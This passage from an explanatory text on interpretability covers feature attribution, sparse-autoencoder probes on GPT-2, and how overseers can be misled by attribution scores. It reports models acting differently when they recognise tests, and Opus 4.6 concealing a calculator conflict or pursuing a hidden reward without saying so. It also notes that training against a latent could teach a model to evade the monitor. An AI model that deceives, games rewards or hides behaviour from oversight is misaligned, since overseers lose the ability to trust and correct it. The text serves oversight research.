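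To measure real effects, they went back to GPT-2 itself and added a set amount of one latent at a time, scaled to its usual activity. They recorded how far this moved the logit of "wonderful" relative to the logit of "awful". They tested the 116 latents that the linear probe used and that were active on at least 5% of sentences. The table gives rank correlations between scores and effects, with an asterisk where the result survived correction for multiple tests.

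| Source of the ranking | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, weights alone | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Network probe, SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Network probe, integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Network probe, gradient times difference | 0.20 | −0.03 |

For the network probe, the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than any of them correlated with the effects. A correlation of 0.28 means that one ranking accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other.

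The near-zero figures for direction look alarming, but for the linear probe they follow almost entirely from the way the scores were averaged. All three methods then reduce to

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight on latent $j$, $\bar{x}_j$ is the latent's average activity over the 2,000 sentences, and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 background sentences. Both groups are random samples from the same dataset, so the two averages estimate the same quantity and the sign of their difference is mostly luck. Multiplying the weight by that difference scrambles its sign. This is Morris's problem with signed means again, and it explains why the weights alone did much better on direction.

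Scores for single sentences avoid this averaging, and they predicted the direction of the ablation effect better than average scores did. But among the latents active in a sentence, their correlation with direction was still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network. They were no better than average scores at predicting the size of the effect when Xie and Al-Moubayed compared only active latents. With silent latents included, the single-sentence scores correlated far better with size, at 0.41 against −0.27 for the linear probe. Most of that gap came from the silent latents, which have no effect when ablated but can still have a high average score.

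They also tested the methods on sentences with known changes, either adding a clause with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleting a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether the scores identified the latents whose activity had changed. The scores ranked a changed latent above an unchanged one 79% of the time for insertions but only 52% for deletions, where guessing would give 50%. Yet GPT-2's relative probability of "wonderful" and "awful" shifted in the expected direction for 77% of deletions, so the missing word did affect the model's output.

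Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents. There may also be a simpler reason. The scores are for the edited sentence, where a latent for the deleted word is inactive, so its score is $-w_j\mu_j$, which is close to zero for any latent that is rarely active. For the same reason, if a model gives a harmful answer because a refusal latent failed to activate, attribution against average activity would give that latent a score close to zero. An investigator could find the latent by instead comparing against a similar prompt that the model refused.

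These results come from one small model, one dictionary and one task. The scores explain a probe, while the effects are on the model's next word. A probe can rely on a latent that GPT-2 doesn't use, so some of the gap may come from differences between the probe and the model. OpenAI's latent attribution doesn't have this problem because its gradient runs through the language model itself. The 0.28 figure is a good reason to distrust explanations of a probe as explanations of the model, but it isn't a general estimate of how accurate attribution is.

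### Ignoring a feature because its score is low

An overseer who dismisses every low-scoring feature assumes that features with small individual effects also have a small combined effect. This assumption can fail when features act as backups for each other, or when many features each support a behaviour a little.

Suppose a harmful token's logit exceeds the acceptable token's by 4. Ten latents contribute 0.1 each, and a thousand others contribute 0.003 each. The ten would rank far above the rest, but suppressing all ten only reduces the difference to 3, which lowers the harmful token's probability from 98% to 95%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report something similar for factual knowledge. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to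 that fact.

An investigator can check the shortlist by keeping it intact and replacing all the low-scoring latents at once. If the behaviour weakens, the shortlist is incomplete. If it survives, the investigator still has to suppress the shortlisted latents and leave everything else unchanged, because a backup can stay inactive as long as the shortlisted latents are active.

### Treating a high-scoring feature as the cause

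If ablating a feature changes an answer, the answer depended on that feature. But overseers who call the feature a "cause" usually mean more than this. They expect its label to explain the behaviour and to show how to fix it.

Labels often describe when a feature is active, which can differ from what the feature does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote a Gospel. The neuron's automatically generated label, based on what activates it, doesn't include the name. A correct label can also be incomplete, as with the evaluation-awareness neurons that turned out to also carry refusal.

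A feature can also be a real cause of one answer but a poor guide to the fault behind it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean, Arabic or another language. In the transcripts studied, the model represented the language long before writing in it. An attribution for a Russian answer might well have ranked a latent for Russian first. Suppressing that latent might have kept the answer in English, but it would not have stopped the answers in Korean. The researchers later found malformed training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

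To check a proposed cause, an investigator should suppress the feature in the original model, on prompts not used in the ranking, and compare the result with suppressing random features of similar activity. The explanation should also predict something new. In one transcript where the model answered in Russian, the obvious cue was the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed it to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, which ruled out that explanation.

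### Taking a lower score after retraining as proof of a repair

Suppose developers retrain a model that gave fraudulent advice, and the fraud latent's attribution score falls by three-quarters. The drop is good news only if the score still measures what it did before retraining.

The latent's direction comes from a dictionary trained on the old model. If retraining has rotated the model's own fraud direction by an angle $\theta$, the activity and slope measured along the old direction each shrink by a factor of $\cos\theta$. OpenAI's attribution score multiplies activity by slope, so it shrinks by a factor of $\cos^2\theta$. At 60 degrees, the score is a quarter of what it was, even if the model's fraud feature contributes as much to the answer as before.

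An ablation score can also fall because retraining creates a second feature that can produce the advice on its own. The behaviour is then an OR of the two features, so ablating the first doesn't change the advice, and that feature's score drops to zero.

The risk is greater if developers use the score as a training target. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives a related warning about optimising too hard for any stand-in measure. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model thinking "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but fail on real strategic deception. Training against a fraud latent could similarly teach a model to give the same advice without activating that latent.

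An investigator can check the retrained model by measuring the behaviour again. Rare behaviour takes many prompts to measure, since 3,000 answers without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that failures are rarer than about one in 1,000. The investigator should also train a new dictionary on the retrained model and rank the new latents, because a comparison that uses only the old dictionary can't reveal a new route to the same behaviour.

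### Trusting a score because several methods agree

Agreement between methods is good evidence when they are likely to make different mistakes. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their scores is roughly the product of each method's correlation with the true effects. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's network probe, SHAP and integrated gradients each had a correlation of about 0.28 with the measured effects. Independent errors would therefore give a correlation of about 0.08 between the two methods, but the actual figure was at least 0.42.

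Noise in the measured effects could explain some of this, because it lowers the 0.28 figures without affecting the agreement between methods. But noise would have to make up about four-fifths of the variation in the effects to explain the whole gap. Shared errors are a much more likely explanation, since the methods were applied to the same probe and sentences, with the same dictionary and background. For the linear probe, algebra guarantees that the methods agree perfectly, yet their scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the effects.

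An investigator should therefore look for a source of error that all the methods share. If they share a dictionary, the second method should be one that doesn't use a dictionary. If they all rely on gradients, an exact ablation will help more than another gradient method. An investigator can also plant a known change, as Xie and Al-Moubayed did by inserting and deleting sentiment, and test all the methods against it, since the change doesn't depend on any of them.

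### Carrying a ranking from tests into deployment

Changing the mix of prompts can change how features rank, as the previous sections showed. Evaluation awareness adds a problem that reweighting the prompts can't fix, because the model may represent that it is being tested.

Let $F$ be 1 when a fraud latent is active and 0 otherwise, and let $E$ be 1 when the model represents the conversation as a test. Suppose the behaviour score is

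$$Y = F\,(1 - 0.9E)$$

so that recognising a test removes 90% of the harm. If $E$ is 1 on every test prompt, it never varies, and its first-order and total indices are both zero. The fraud latent gets all the variance. In deployment $E$ is always 0, and the indices are the same again. Neither ranking shows that the harm is ten times greater in deployment. If the investigator mixes the two kinds of prompt equally, and $F$ is independently active half the time, the total index of $E$ rises to 57%.

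Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Nanda and colleagues, its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The rate in deployment may be different, since steering against evaluation awareness may also weaken refusal. Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty is verifying that such a change results from reduced evaluation awareness rather than a side effect of the intervention.

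The best check is to repeat the ranking on real conversations, or on tests that the model is less likely to recognise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewriting test inputs to be more realistic reduced their measure of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. An investigator should analyse the original and rewritten inputs together, because analysing each set separately would miss the influence of a feature that varies only between them.

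### Sensitivity auditing

All five mistakes can happen without anyone wanting a particular answer. But a developer may want to release a model, and a critic may want to stop it. Sensitivity analysts handle such situations with sensitivity auditing, which Saltelli and colleagues describe as an extension of sensitivity analysis to cases with policy at stake. It requires the analyst to check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainties in the inputs.

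Leamer points out that clients may dislike the range of outcomes an honest analysis produces, for example when a cost-benefit study shows possible large losses as well as large gains. Modellers may then be tempted to adjust the input ranges until the output looks acceptable.

People who attribute model behaviour to features face the same temptation, because their choice of prompts determines how much everything else varies. Suppose a fraud latent contributes a variance of 1 to the behaviour score and all other features together contribute 1, so the latent's share is 50%. If a developer adds varied prompts that raise the other features' contribution to 9, the share falls to 10%, even though the latent has the same effect as before. If a critic instead chooses prompts so similar that the other features contribute only 0.1, the share rises to 91%, again with no change in the latent's effect.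 The developer could defend the varied prompts as broad coverage, and the critic could defend the similar ones as a controlled comparison.

Reporting the raw effect beside the share would expose this, since only the share changes. Other choices need similar treatment, so a report to an overseer should state:

- the decision that the ranking is meant to inform, and whether the investigator chose the method before seeing any results;
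- what the score explains (the model's output, a judge's rating or a probe) and how often that measure is wrong;
- where the prompts came from, how many contained the behaviour, and which ones the investigator left out;
- the replacement value or steering strength, and why it suits the decision;
- effects in their original units, with the total variance behind any percentage;
- how many features the investigator screened, how many they then tested by intervention, and how many of those tests found nothing;
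- each feature's range of ranks under the alternatives tried, including those that weakened the conclusion.

With the list, someone else can also repeat the analysis with different choices. For a contested release, the overseer could ask a person with no stake in the outcome to choose one of the prompt sets, ideally before the developer has seen any rankings. This would show whether the conclusion depends on who picked the prompts, though it wouldn't settle which prompts are right.

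### Why scores are still worth computing

The case for attribution is that even a weak score helps investigators choose which hundred latents to test by intervention.

As a rough guide, suppose that scores and true effects are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.28. A shortlist of the top 100 latents out of two million would then include about 11 from the true top 1%, compared with one in a random selection. Eleven can be enough to start an investigation, so the score is useful for finding candidates. But the true top 1% contains 20,000 latents, and the shortlist misses nearly all of them, so the score is almost useless for ruling features out.

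An irrelevant latent on the shortlist also does little harm, because a single test can rule it out. OpenAI followed this pattern in its steering checks, using the attribution ranking to find candidates and the interventions as evidence. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary results that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour, which could improve the choice of candidates.

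Even a surprising entry on the list is useful. Saltelli and colleagues point out that when a model depends strongly on an input everyone thought irrelevant, the analyst has found either an unexpected property of the model or an error in it. For a language model, the error could also be in the judge, the prompts or the dictionary, and an overseer would want to know about any such error before relying on the results.

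### How laboratories use this evidence

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is the growing need to investigate misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. These investigations often depend on attributing a model's decision to particular parts of its context.

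To build a natural-language autoencoder, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variance. But training doesn't directly reward truth, and the descriptions often contain false details. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool might name a king the passage never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur over several tokens.

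The researchers therefore treat a description as a hypothesis and test it in other ways. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how features affect one another and the answer, supported this. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was processing the problem, and the reported answer was more strongly connected to that early answer than to the tool's result.

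The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded only that the model had noticed the discrepancy. An overseer who saw just a high score for a deception feature could easily have concluded that the model had planned to deceive.

In another case, Opus 4.6 was told to give an odd number but learned from a system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the tool's description of the model's state, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. Steering the model with the difference between the two sets of activations produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction. A similar experiment with rhymes worked only about half the time.

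Evaluation awareness is harder to confirm because nobody can observe what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked that their measure rose and fell when it should. It flagged test transcripts more often than transcripts of real use. It also flagged two of 50 transcripts from internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This supports the measure as an average over many transcripts, but it is much less help to an overseer judging a single description of one transcript. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the tool may invent the thinking it is meant to monitor. The tests on known text partly support this objection, because they can measure false claims about the input but not about the model's thinking.

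Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction a year before Lindsey's update. Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that the team had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead judge its methods by proxy tasks, measurable problems on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal. Examples include extracting a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively.

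Nanda and colleagues' experience with sparse autoencoders was part of the reason. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the dictionaries reconstructed activations, and later felt they had learned little about what the dictionaries were useful for. They learned more from proxy tasks. They had hoped that probes built on latents would generalise better than ordinary probes, which mostly didn't happen, but latents were useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for. The direction that worked best against evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without a dictionary. The team now recommends trying the simplest methods first, and building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

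This approach lets an overseer judge a method by whether it has succeeded on a similar problem with a known answer. The standard is demanding because a hidden goal that researchers trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many techniques for monitoring AI systems as new, with poorly understood limits, and warns that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. A method that passed its tests on one model therefore needs testing again on newer models.
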